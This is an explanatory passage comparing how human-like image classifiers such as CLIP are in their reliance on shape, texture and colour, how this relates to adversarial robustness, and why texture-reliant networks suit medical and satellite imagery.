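CLIP's results were the closest to people's in all four tests. However, the vision-language models in the study by Hesse and colleagues were less robust than ordinary networks with similar designs, and their average score under AutoAttack was only 0.01. If classifiers were easy to attack because they used different visible cues from people, models like CLIP should be among the hardest to fool. A model can apparently rely on shape, texture and colour in much the same proportions as people and still be vulnerable to changes that people cannot see.

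By contrast, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites studies in which models that more closely resembled human perception were also harder to attack, but it describes the relationship as poorly understood. "Human-like" can mean several things, including having internal activity that resembles the brain's, and a model may be human-like in one sense but not another.

Human-like vision is not always the right goal. Burgert and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ResNet-50s trained on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial or satellite images. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, the medical networks depended more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks depended more on texture. Farmland and residential areas have no characteristic outline and are recognisable largely by their repeating patterns. Texture is a core feature for that task, so training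 a network to ignore it would remove information the network needs.
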